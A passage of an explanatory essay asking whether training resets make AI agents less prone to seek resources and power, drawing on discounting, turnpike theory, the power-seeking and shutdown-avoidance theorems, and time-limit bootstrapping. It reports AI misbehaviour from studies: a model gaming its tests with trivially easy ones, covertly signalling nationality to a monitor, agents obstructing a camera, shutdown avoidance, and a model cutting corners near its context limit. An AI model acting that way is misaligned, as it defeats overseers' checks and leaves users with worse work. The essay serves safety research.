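# Training Episodes and Human Lifetimes: Does Resetting an AI Make It Less Likely to Want Money, Rank and Power?

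## What is the difference between a human life and a training episode?

A worker who saves part of this year's wages can still spend the money in ten years. An AI agent learning to play a computer game may also collect coins and use them to buy useful things, but it loses them when the game restarts. This difference matters to a dispute in AI safety. Many people want money, status and power for their own sake, and some researchers expect trained AI systems to end up the same way. One objection is that people learn to want these things over a single continuous life in which savings and rank stay useful, while an AI usually learns in short runs that each start from nothing.

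### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot body, or a computer with a bug to fix. The environment returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely and actions that led to low reward less likely.

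Most training of this kind happens in episodes. An episode is one bounded run of a task, such as one play of the game or one attempt to fix the bug. It ends when the agent wins, loses, finishes or runs out of time, and a reset then returns the environment to a starting state. The next episode begins the same way however the last one went, so even an agent that finished rich starts again with no money.

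An action can have good effects long after the agent takes it, so the training algorithm credits it with the rewards that follow as well as the immediate one. The total is the return. For an episode of T steps, the return from the beginning is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ^(T−1)R_T

where R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The symbol γ (gamma) stands for the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Take an episode of three steps with rewards of 0, 0 and 5, and set γ at 0.9. The return is 0.81 × 5, or 4.05. The sum stops at step T, and a coin still in the purse at that point adds nothing to it.

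The horizon is how far ahead an action's consequences can still affect its return. Both the end of the episode and the discount factor, γ, limit it. With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives a thousand steps later counts for less than a ten-thousandth of its undiscounted value, even if the episode is still running.

The agent keeps what it has learned when an episode resets. In a modern system the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. The weights carry over from one episode to the next, since otherwise the agent could never improve. After a million games, the agent has kept the skill it gained but none of the coins, whereas a person in middle age has kept both skills and savings.

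Two things happen at the end of an ordinary episode, and engineers can separate them: the environment goes back to its start, and the return stops counting. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, distinguish episodic tasks, in which rewards after the reset do not matter, from continuing tasks, in which all rewards do. Video games are their example of the first kind, and managing an investment portfolio is one of their examples of the second. But a continuing task can have resets too. In one set of experiments they rewarded simulated robots for moving forward quickly, put a robot back at its start whenever it was about to fall or had flipped over, charged it 10 points for the reset, and went on counting whatever it earned afterwards. They then compared the resulting policies with those that the same algorithms had learned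 in ordinary episodes, scoring both by the continuing rule. The policies that had trained under the continuing rule did better, by choosing actions that earned more and led to more frequent resets. An agent for which a fall ends all reward has reason to avoid falling at almost any price. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the ordinary episodes also had a time limit, and a robot's gait is a long way from a bank balance. Still, it is evidence that the reach of the return, which need not end at the reset, changes what an agent learns. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a term for the span of consequences that training directly pressures a model to care about, the "incentivized episode".)

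Episodes are an engineering convention with practical benefits. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that learning over one continuous lifetime is in some sense the default in the general theory, but the usual benchmarks seldom test it. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) contrast the continual, non-episodic world in which people and animals learn with benchmarks that at the time reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, or a few seconds to a few minutes of activity. But when Wan and colleagues removed resets altogether, their algorithms generally learned worse, partly because a reset frees an agent from a dead end it cannot escape on its own.

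In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) describe the language models of that time as also working mostly in short episodes. A user makes a request, the model answers after perhaps a few steps of reasoning or tool use, and little or nothing carries over to the next exchange. The agent aims only at outcomes within the current episode. People live in one stream of actions and observations that runs for years, and can choose an action now for the sake of their health or a scientific result much later. Silver and Sutton think developers can and should give AI agents such streams too.

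### Wanting a thing for what it brings, and wanting it for itself

An instrumental goal is something a person pursues because it helps them get something else. Someone saving for a deposit on a house wants the money instrumentally, and if a relative gives them the house, they no longer have that reason to want it. An intrinsic desire is for something for its own sake, and it persists when the thing no longer helps to get anything else. A retired executive who has more money than the family could ever spend, but still minds slipping down a list of the wealthiest people, has such a desire.

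Wanting something for its own sake and wanting it because it is useful usually produce the same behaviour. To tell them apart, one has to find a case in which the thing is no longer useful and see whether the pursuit stops. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes the same distinction for neural networks. On a strict reading of its definition, a network has a goal of its own only if it pursues the goal even when doing so is not instrumentally useful. The paper also describes a small experiment by other researchers that fits this test rather well, though "desire" may be too strong a word for what a toy agent has. The agent earned reward for opening boxes, and each box took one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was worth having. At test time there were more keys than boxes, and the agent went on collecting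 keys even though most of them could no longer open anything.

The distinction matters in practice for safety because an AI system with an intrinsic desire for money or computing power still has a reason to gather them after it finishes a task, while a system that gathers them only to finish the task does not.

### The analogy with people

The expectation that AI systems will acquire such desires is based partly on the human case. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) considers what goals might emerge in Agent-3, an imagined AI system that can do the work of a research engineer. One of the six hypotheses is headed "Proxies and/or instrumentally convergent goals". A proxy is a goal that correlates with reward during training but not elsewhere. Instrumentally convergent goals are proxies that help with almost any aim, such as knowledge, power and resources.

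Kokotajlo's first illustration is a tiny network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay towards the top right. When the experimenters put the cheese somewhere else, the network went past it to the corner. Kokotajlo thinks people are similar. Evolution selects their genes for reproductive success, and within each lifetime dopamine and other processes strengthen some connections in the brain and weaken others. Yet few people care mainly about spreading their genes or about the reinforcement itself. They care about their reputation among their peers, their careers, honesty and making the world better. Kokotajlo's explanation is that these things are salient and that success in pursuing them correlates highly with reinforcement or genetic fitness. An AI system might similarly develop a drive to accumulate resources, since doing so is often useful.

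A proposed mechanism also describes how the pursuit of resources could change from instrumental to intrinsic. At first, the model gathers resources because it reasons that they will help it be helpful. But repeating this reasoning every time uses computation and occasionally interferes with the task, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit of gathering resources.

Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that proxies or convergent goals would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour, and two colleagues, Thomas and Eli, gave 80% and 50%. These figures cover both kinds of goal together, so they don't give a separate probability for a drive towards money or power, and several hypotheses can be true at once. The three made their estimates knowing that Agent-3's training consists overwhelmingly of tasks much shorter than a week, such as mathematics puzzles and coding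 challenges.

Kokotajlo also gives an argument against the idea, which is that convergent goals are rather specific compared with all the other proxies a model might pick up. A related worry about proxies in general is that the goals the developers intended would also earn high reward in training, so the model might learn those instead. Neither point concerns resets.

The reset objection depends on which part of an AI's training corresponds to a human life. Kokotajlo matches learning within a lifetime to the whole training process, and in a footnote uses "lifetime" for a long series of episodes. Ngo and colleagues, in an endnote, compare the limited time for which one copy of a model runs with the decades over which people are "trained". Both comparisons are reasonable. A training run is like a life because the learner's weights, like a brain's connections, keep changing throughout, and an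 episode is like a life because possessions last until it ends. A person learns and keeps possessions over the same lifetime, but an agent's training run usually lasts longer than a single episode.

### The objection in four steps

Accumulation here means giving up reward now to build a stock of something, such as money, rank, tools or information, that may bring reward later.

1. People come to want wealth and rank for their own sake because these keep paying through one continuing life.
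2. In episodic training, an agent's gains stop paying at the reset.
3. Episodic training therefore rewards accumulation less than a human life does.
4. Accumulation is therefore less likely to become an intrinsic desire in the agent.

Someone who accepts all four steps can still think that an AI system might come to want power, though with a lower probability than the human case suggests. Ngo and colleagues expect models to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. Since many real tasks require resources, they think training could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them. The objector can agree about how models learn goals and reply that resources are less useful when a reset removes them every few minutes.

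Each step calls for a different kind of evidence, and each could be false while the others are true.

The evidence for step 1 comes from psychology and the study of animal learning. The step contains two claims, that people want wealth and rank intrinsically and that they do so because the payoff lasts. The second claim could be false even if the first is true, for instance if natural selection made some of the desire for rank innate, so that people have it before they gain anything from rank. The contrast with humans would then be much weaker, though short episodes might still discourage accumulation in machines.

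Whether step 2 is true depends on how engineers have set up a particular training run, so we can check it by inspecting the environment and the algorithm. It is true by construction for the game with the coins. It is less certain where the agent can affect something that the reset does not change. Ngo and colleagues mention the beliefs of human supervisors, which persist across episodes and could shape later ones.

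Step 3 is mostly mathematics. A reset limits how much an agent can gain from saving coins, but the limit may be high. For example, a tool that an agent buys in the first minute of an hour-long game can earn back its price many times before the game ends. Human lives end too, so both horizons are finite, and much depends on how quickly saving pays off. Step 2 can therefore be entirely true of a task in which saving is still the best policy.

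Only experiments on trained models can test step 4 directly. The agent with the keys suggests that the step shouldn't be stated too strongly, because rewards within a single game were enough to make the agent keep collecting keys after they stopped being useful. But the experiment didn't include a second agent whose keys carried over from one game to the next, so it can't show whether longer-lasting gains would have made the habit stronger. Language models also learn from human writing before any reinforcement learning begins, and Kokotajlo treats that text as a possible separate source of goals. A model could pick up a wish for wealth or rank from the text even if no episode had ever rewarded it for saving.

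## When does accumulation pay if the episode will end?

Step 3 of the objection is that episodic training rewards accumulation less than a human life does. Whether that is true depends mostly on how long a stock takes to make up for what was given up to build it, and a very small model can show how.

### Working and building

An agent has T steps and spends each one either working or building. At first, it earns 1 per working step. It earns nothing for a building step, but each one adds 0.1 to what it earns from every later working step. Later earnings are not discounted. After the last step, the reset wipes everything.

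Any building should come first. If the agent works and then builds, swapping the two steps lets the working step earn 0.1 more and changes nothing else. So the only choice is n, the number of building steps at the start, and the return is

(T − n)(1 + 0.1n)

where T − n is the number of working steps left and 1 + 0.1n is what each one earns. This is highest at n = (T − 10)/2, or at zero if T is below 10.

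| Steps in the episode | Best number of building steps | Share of the episode | Best return | Return without building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 25% | 22.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 45 | 45% | 302.5 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 4,995 | 49.95% | 2,505,002.5 | 10,000 |

The first building step costs the agent 1 in lost pay and adds 0.1 to its pay for each later working step, so it needs ten working steps to break even. A ten-step episode is too short, because only nine steps remain after building. Later building steps cost more because the agent gives up higher pay to take them. After 45 building steps, a working step earns 5.5, so another building step would need 55 working steps to break even. In a 100-step episode, 55 steps remain at that point and building would use one of them, so the agent stops building.

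The threshold depends on how quickly building makes up for the time it takes. If each building step adds b instead of 0.1, the first one takes 1/b working steps to break even, and the best share of the episode to spend building is ½(1 − 1/(bT)). The episode's length, T, affects this share only through bT, the number of break-even periods that fit into the episode. If a person's training breaks even in ten years and their career lasts forty, four periods fit and the best share is 37.5%. If an agent's tool breaks even in three steps and the episode lasts sixty, twenty periods fit and the best share is 47.5%. The agent therefore has more reason to build, even though its episode is much shorter than the person's career.

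Resets therefore discourage some kinds of accumulation far more than others. An agent that will be reset in an hour gains nothing from a good reputation that takes years to bring any benefit, but it may do well to write a script that saves a minute on each run. Resets discourage seeking rank more than gathering tools or information, and their effect on seeking money depends on what the agent can buy before the episode ends.

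Well above the threshold, a longer life hardly changes the share of time that the best policy spends building. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 raises it from 45% to just under 50%, so resets alone do not make accumulation rare.

The objector can still say that an agent loses more by failing to build when its life is longer. An agent that never builds gets 89% of the best possible return in a 20-step episode, 33% in a 100-step episode and 0.4% in a 10,000-step episode. The final stock is also about a hundred times larger in the 10,000-step episode than in the 100-step one. If the strength of an acquired desire depends on how much return the stock has yielded, and not just on how often the agent has gathered it, a long life could still produce a stronger desire.

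The limit of one half depends on this model's assumption that every building step adds the same amount. If each one instead raised the reward per step by 10%, as with savings that earn compound interest, the best policy would build until only 10 or 11 steps were left. Building would then take up about half of a 20-step episode, 90% of a 100-step episode and 99.9% of a 10,000-step one. The threshold is the same, but the share spent building keeps rising over a wider range of episode lengths above it.

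### An end that could come at any time

If the agent instead lives for ever with a discount factor γ, working from the start is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Building once and then working for ever is worth 1.1γ/(1 − γ), because each step of work yields 1.1 instead of 1 but the work starts one step later. Building once is better only if 1.1γ > 1, so γ must exceed 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An agent with a γ of 0.9 never builds, even though it lives for ever.

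A constant chance that the episode will end has the same effect as a discount. Suppose the agent values all rewards equally, but the episode has a 1% chance of ending after each step. The agent has a 0.99 chance of collecting the next reward, a 0.99² chance of collecting the one after that, and so on. Its expected return is the same as it would be in an episode that never ends, with a γ of 0.99. If the agent also discounts future rewards with a γ of 0.99, the two factors multiply to give an effective discount factor of 0.9801.

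The break-even point is 11 steps in both the endless case and the fixed episode, though in the endless case it is an average. An agent with a constant chance 1 − γ of ending after each step lives for 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, so the threshold of γ = 1/1.1 corresponds to an average life of 11 steps. With a fixed end, the first whole building step breaks even at 11 steps, because one building step and ten working steps at 1.1 earn 11, the same as working for all 11 steps at 1.

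Above the threshold, the best policy for an uncertain end differs from the best policy for a known one. With a γ of 0.99, episodes last 100 steps on average, and the best policy builds for the first 89 (90 would do equally well). That is about twice as much building as in an episode with a known end at step 100. When the chance of ending is constant, an agent that has survived 50 steps can still expect another 100, whereas an agent with a fixed end has only 50 left. The policy is risky, since about 59% of such episodes end before the agent has earned anything. But the few very long episodes earn so much that the average return is about 405, against 100 for an agent that only works. An uncertain end can thus encourage more accumulation than a certain one, which also matters for agents that cannot see the clock.

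### An end that the agent can see coming

Any stock left when the episode ends is worthless, so if the end is known, the best policy stops adding to the stock some time before then. If the agent can turn the stock back into reward, as with coins it can spend, it should also spend what it has before the end.

If the model is changed so that the stock wears out by 1% each step, the agent has to keep building to maintain it. Over a very long life, the best level is 45 units. At that level, 0.45 units wear out each step, so the agent spends 45% of its steps replacing them and earns 5.5 on each of the rest, an average of about 3 per step. With a larger stock, the agent would lose more from the extra steps spent on upkeep than it would gain from earning more on each working step.

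When the episode is known to end at step 1,000, the best policy has three phases. It builds without a break for about 60 steps, until it has 45 units. It holds the stock there for about 860 steps. For the last 80 steps or so, it works and stops replacing what wears out, and the stock falls to about 20. If the episode lasts 10,000 steps, only the middle phase gets longer.

The turnpike theorem in economics concerns how a planner should build up capital over a long but limited period. If the period is long enough, the best plan stays close to the path that would be best over an infinite time for most of the period, almost regardless of the capital at the start or the capital required at the end. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named the idea in 1958 after the American word for a toll road, because a driver going a long way will make a detour to reach the fast road and leave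 it only near the destination.

For most of a long episode, an agent that will lose everything at the end should behave almost exactly like one that will live forever. They differ mainly in the last phase, when the agent that will be reset runs down its stock. This is a theorem about ideal planners, and people don't always follow it; many retirees, for example, keep their savings. If training included many such endings, the agent could learn when to stop accumulating as well as when to start. In an episode too short for the middle phase, running down the stock would make up more of the agent's experience.

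### What the power-seeking theorem proves

So far the question has been whether accumulation helps to earn a fixed reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked instead what proportion of possible rewards make it best to gain power. They mention turnpike theory, in which certain paths of accumulation also tend to be best, as an earlier example of this kind of convergence.

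They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent there could do on average across many possible reward functions if it acted optimally for each. Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 per step on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either will pick the better one and get 2/3 on average. Having the choice gives it more power, although under some reward functions the single state has the highest reward.

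An action counts as best for "most" rewards if, when any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states, the action is better than its rival in at least as many of the shuffled versions as it is worse. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the futures open to it on the right contain an exact copy of those on the left, plus some extra ones. Whenever a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes right better, so right is better in at least as many versions as left.

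This result holds for every discount factor from 0 to 1, so it applies even when the horizon is short. Its weakness is that it requires the exact copy, and Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries it needs as hard to satisfy.

Their result about shutdown applies to many more environments, but it assumes a discount factor of 1 (γ = 1), by which they mean that the agent maximises its average reward over endless time. Temporary rewards then don't affect the average, so all that matters is where the agent ends up. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent can reach several other states where it could stay, most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, including ones unrelated to the game's own score.

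The paper proves less for γ slightly below 1. Its measure of power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that strictly gains power at γ = 1 also gains it when γ is close enough to 1. The paper leaves open whether such an action is also optimal for most rewards at those values of γ. It conjectures, but does not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources when γ is near 1. All of the results describe optimal policies, not how agents learn, and real training rarely reaches an optimal policy in complicated environments.

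A γ of 1 also means something different in a short episode than in an endless life. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates tasks with a fixed number of steps, tasks that stop at a terminal state, endless discounted tasks and tasks scored by long-run average reward. One can fit an episode into the shutdown result by treating each possible final outcome as a state that lasts for ever. Under suitable symmetries, the result then favours moves that keep more final outcomes within reach. This gives an agent a reason to gather options during the episode, but not to want anything after it.

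Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend results about optimal agents to trained ones. They assume that training gives the agent a goal picked at random from all those consistent with its behaviour in training. They then prove that, in a new situation where the agent can shut down or carry on, it is likely to carry on. The proof compares the single reward for shutting down with the repeated rewards from another state that the agent can keep returning to. It works only if the discount factor, γ, is high enough for the discounted future visits to add up to more than one. For example, suppose the agent would reach a state ten steps later than it would reach shutdown, and could then stay there. With a γ of 0.9, staying for ever is worth about 3.5 visits. With a γ of 0.8, it is worth about half a visit, so the argument fails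 for that state. As γ rises, more states qualify, and a larger proportion of the possible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

This partly supports the objection, because an agent with short-term goals has less reason to stay running. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that goals are picked at random, and the proof also assumes that the new situation leads to no state the agent saw in training.

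### How OpenAI lengthened a horizon

Discount factors were an important practical choice in the large game-playing systems of the late 2010s. OpenAI published how it changed the discount while training OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in April 2019. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 of the agent's steps. Players gather gold and use it to buy items that make their characters stronger, and they lose all of this when the game ends.

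OpenAI (2018) reported in June that it had raised the discount factor γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during its latest training run. This lengthened a reward's half-life, the delay that halves its value, from 46 seconds to five minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) instead measures the horizon as the length of a step divided by 1 − γ, which is about 1.4 times the half-life. By that measure, the horizon grew from 60 seconds to 840 seconds over the whole project. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the γ for the 840-second horizon as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. Even that horizon was less than a third of a typical game, so the discount limited the agent's foresight well before the reset did.

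Berner and colleagues also tested the effect of the horizon directly by taking an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continuing its training with several others. Longer horizons raised the win rate, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains got smaller. So the agent could use payoffs minutes away, even though the end of the game would wipe all its gold.

Early in training, when its horizon was shorter, the agent preferred large fights to saving resources for later, and it could not recover if it fell behind. Later, with a longer horizon, it avoided fights when it was behind and gathered resources instead. This fits the model, but the agent was also becoming much more skilled, so the change in horizon may not be the cause. Gold is also an awkward test, because the developers rewarded the agent for collecting resources and used a script to decide which items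 it bought. OpenAI noted that the agent often gave up gold to win control of the map, which helped it later. A longer horizon favours accumulating whatever is most useful over that horizon, which in this game was sometimes territory rather than money.

### Do language models discount at all?

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers apply reinforcement learning to language models, found that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1, which means they don't discount later rewards. The model often gets a single reward at the end, for instance for a correct answer. With γ at 1, the return from every earlier action equals that final reward, however long the response is.

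*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a practical reason not to set the discount factor γ below 1. When the only useful training signal comes at the end of a response, a γ below 1 shrinks that signal.

Many methods go further and give every part of a run the same credit. In group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task. The algorithm takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If an attempt scored above average, training makes everything the model did in it more likely. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProCredit* that under GRPO and two similar methods, RLOO and DAPO, a turn that advances the task gets the same credit as one that only looks something up.

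In the build-or-work model, an agent that spends a step building gives up what it could have earned by working. When there is only a final score, it gives up nothing by taking an extra step, as long as it still finishes within its limit. Suppose a coding agent has 30 turns to fix a bug and gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass. If it spends one turn writing a script that reproduces the bug, and this raises its chance of success from 50% to 60%, its expected return goes up by 0.1. The script has to help before the episode ends, so there is still a payback threshold, but it is much lower than in the model. Step 3 of the objection therefore looks weak here for stocks that are useful within the task.

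Developers do sometimes penalise extra steps. Yang and colleagues describe methods that penalise long responses, including one that gives no reward to responses over a length limit and gradually tightens that limit. Discounting also penalises extra steps, and *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is one of the exceptions that set γ below 1. *GEM* (2025) describes an experiment in which a small model had to guess a number from 1 to 50, and learned after each guess whether the answer was higher or lower. Extra turns were unnecessary in this game, and smaller values of γ led the model to use fewer of them and approach the best possible strategy, which is to halve the remaining range each time.

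On harder tasks, the extra turns may be necessary. Ma and colleagues trained models of three sizes to complete tasks across several simulated apps, such as changing one alarm and switching off the others. Their method reruns the task's checks after every turn and rewards progress. With γ at 1, a turn in which the model only reads the list of alarms gets as much credit as the next turn, in which it changes one. With γ at 0.95, the reading turn gets less credit than the next one, and every turn of a long successful attempt gets less than the turn at the same position in a short one. They call this a "length tax".

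The discount made the two smaller models' attempts 9% and 20% shorter than under GRPO, and they completed fewer tasks, mainly medium and hard ones. Removing it raised the share of tasks completed from 68.5% to 71.5% for the smallest model, from 68.2% to 78.2% for the middle one and from 65.1% to 78.7% for the largest, which gained the most. A developer could use a lower γ to make an agent less inclined to gather things during a task, but on this evidence the agent would also get worse at tasks that need many steps.

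## Where does the training signal actually stop?

Step 2 of the objection is that an agent's gains stop benefiting it at the reset. A reset does remove what the agent has gained, but whether it also removes the incentive to seek those gains depends on the training algorithm. Some algorithms credit an action with the rewards that would have followed if the episode had continued, while others stop crediting it with later rewards long before the reset.

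### Episodes in name and in effect

Carlsmith distinguishes the incentivized episode, the span of time that training pressures a model to care about, from the intuitive episode. The intuitive episode is whatever natural-seeming unit the developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with a user. If a training run lasts from January to July, nothing after July can affect the updates, so the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, though it may be much shorter.

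The training signal can stop before an episode ends or reach past it. In OpenAI's Dota 2 training, the discount factor shrank an action's credit within minutes, although the game lasted 45 minutes. Language models first learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. If each prediction counts as an episode, the signal reaches past it, because the network reuses what it computes at one token when it predicts later ones. Training therefore also adjusts that computation to help with predictions well beyond the next token.

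Carlsmith also imagines an agent that can take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent that always gives gets 10 a day, and one that always takes gets 1. One might expect training to favour giving, since it earns more over the whole run. Carlsmith's understanding, which he calls hazy, is that at least some algorithms favour taking. The simplest policy-gradient methods make an action more likely according to the reward that followed it within the episode. If yesterday's agent gave, today's agent chooses between 10 points and 11. If yesterday's agent took, the choice is between 0 and 1. Taking earns one point more in both cases, and no update credits yesterday's gift with today's 10 points. (A few recent training methods for agents with memory do credit actions across episodes, on purpose.)

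### Training past a time limit

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) showed that an agent can learn very different behaviour depending on whether the algorithm treats a timeout like an ending that is part of the task, such as a robot falling over.

Many algorithms learn a value, V, for each state, which is a prediction of the return from that state onwards. After each step, the learner moves the value of the state it has just left towards a target. In the middle of an episode, the target is

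r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward for the step and s′ is the new state. The learner doesn't wait to see the rest of the return, but fills it in with its own prediction. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

Pardo and colleagues give two rules, for two kinds of task. If the time limit is really part of the task, as in a timed match, a timeout is an ending like any other, and the agent needs to know how much time is left:

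- target = r at any ending, including a timeout
- target = r + γV(s′, time left) at every other step

If the time limit is only there to make training easier, the learner should bootstrap past it:

- target = r when the task itself ends
- target = r + γV(s′) at every other step, including a timeout

The choice strongly affects hoarding. Suppose the agent from the build-or-work model is at the last step before a timeout, has built nothing, has a γ of 0.99, and predicts that it would work at every later step. The next state then has a value of 100 if the agent earns 1 per step, or 110 if building has raised its earnings to 1.1. If the timeout counts as the end, the target is 1 for working and 0 for building, so the agent should work. If the learner bootstraps past the timeout, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 for working and 0.99 × 110 = 108.9 for building. The agent then learns to build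 on the last step, even though the reset immediately destroys what it has built.

Pardo and colleagues compared three agents in a small grid where each episode lasted three steps. Reaching one corner earned 50 points, reaching the opposite corner earned 20, and each move lost 1. The agent therefore had to accept a small loss now to get a larger reward later.

The agent that could see how much time was left went to the nearest prize if it had time to get there and otherwise stayed still. The agent that could not see this and whose algorithm counted timeouts as endings always set off for the nearest prize, even when it could not arrive in time. The agent whose algorithm bootstrapped past the timeout always headed for the 50 points, however far away they were.

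The same differences appeared in a simulated one-legged robot that earned reward for hopping forward. With episodes of 300 steps, the agent that could see the clock learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". It gained some extra distance, and the episode ended before the fall could reduce its reward. An agent trained this way to gather money should save early and spend everything before the end, as the turnpike model predicts. It would also have seen many situations in which more money was useless, so training would have given it little reason to want money at all times.

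The agent that could not see the clock did not learn to dive. The same state sometimes came just before a timeout and sometimes long before one, so the learner received conflicting targets for it and settled on something like their average. In a pole-balancing task, the agent that could see the clock learned that the expected return fell as time ran out, while the other learned a constant value. An agent that can't see the clock would likewise learn one average value for a coin, too low at the start of an episode and too high at the end. It might keep collecting coins to the last step because it couldn't tell that the episode was ending. This would look like an intrinsic desire for coins but wouldn't be evidence of one. A fair test needs an agent that can tell when coins have stopped being useful.

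The hopping agent whose algorithm bootstrapped past the timeout trained on episodes of only 200 steps. It still learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, which is 5,000 times as long as its longest training episode. So an agent can learn habits suited to an indefinite future even if resets interrupt it every few seconds. Such resets would barely discourage a habit of saving.

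However, Pardo and colleagues point out that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions. A hopping robot completes many hops in 200 steps, so it can learn what a good landing leads to. But if a savings bond matures after 1,000 steps, and every episode starts with no bonds and lasts 200 steps, the agent never sees a bond pay out and can't learn what it is worth. Starting some episodes with bonds close to maturity would solve this. Bootstrapping can therefore preserve the incentive to gather things that pay off quickly and repeatedly, but it can't preserve the incentive to build a reputation that pays off only after years unless some episodes start close to the payoff.

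### How language-model episodes end

The usual training methods for language models don't add an estimate of later reward when an attempt ends. GRPO, for instance, doesn't learn to estimate the value of the state in which an attempt stops. The model therefore gets no extra score for a script it leaves unused at the end.

But a model usually has some control over when its episode ends. As Yang and colleagues point out, a response is complete when the model produces an end-of-sequence token, so the episode's length depends on the policy being trained. In the robot tasks, a timeout only stopped the agent from earning more. Under the strict length limits described earlier, a model that spends too long preparing also loses credit for the work it has already done.

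Some models have behaved as if they were tracking how much of a run was left. A language model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once, and a long task can fill it. Fortune (2025) reported that Cognition, which makes coding agents, saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 make quicker decisions as it approached this limit. The model sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished because it believed it was running out of space, even when it had plenty. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls this "context anxiety". Its *Scaling Managed Agents* describes responding with context resets, which clear the window and let the model start afresh. The behaviour resembles the robot's dive, though a habit of finishing early could have come from many parts of training. It does suggest that a model's beliefs about when its run will end can matter as much as the actual end point.

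### Cutting the signal short

Developers can also make the incentivized episode shorter than the task. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models. Its method credits each step only with that step's own reward, which is equivalent to a discount factor γ of 0. To keep the agent useful, an overseer can add approval to the reward for steps that look likely to help later.

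In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests and then for code that passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the tests with the later reward for the code, so the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, and code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same rewards but credited the tests only for their own quality. The model still tried easy tests, but training didn't reinforce them. Its measured reward was lower than under ordinary reinforcement learning, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

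An easy test is a small investment because it benefits the model only at the next step. The model stopped making this investment when the signal no longer reached the next step, though the environment and its resets had not changed. In a simple grid world with longer episodes, agents could earn extra reward by using a block to obstruct a camera, and they became more likely to do so as their training horizon grew. These results support the objection's assumption that a shorter signal weakens the incentive to prepare for later gains. But the language models had only two steps per episode, and none of the tasks involved gathering money or anything else that stays useful over many steps.

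The result also depended on how the overseer judged each step. In another task, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve the loan. Knowing the nationality would have helped it score well. When the researchers scored each rewrite by the loan decision a frozen model made from it, the first model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrite. Credit still stopped after one step, but the reward for that step now depended on the loan decision that followed. A developer would bring back the incentive to save in the same way by rewarding an agent's savings because a simulation shows they will be useful.

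Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. An episode therefore need not match a single transcript. If developers train a model to check its own work and reward the checking separately, one transcript contains two episodes. If several agents contribute to one project and share a score, their transcripts all belong to one episode.

Redwood Research also raises the possibility that incentives could extend to other attempts at the same task. Suppose two of the four attempts in a GRPO group succeed and earn 1 each, while the others earn 0. Each success is then one standard deviation above the average. If one successful attempt made the other fail, it would be 1.73 standard deviations above the average, and training would reinforce it more strongly. This is a little like a concern for rank, because training favors doing better than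 the others. The incentive requires some way for one attempt to affect another, such as a shared machine, so isolating the attempts would remove it.

### A game against one's past self

Developers sometimes add an outer loop, a slower process that selects among the results of the main training algorithm. It can favor long-term strategies that the main algorithm doesn't. In Carlsmith's example, a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. If an agent could give up reward in earlier games to do better in the last one, this would select for doing so to some extent, even if the algorithm treated every game separately.

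Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Here an agent plays against its own previous action. Its reward at each step is:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
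|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

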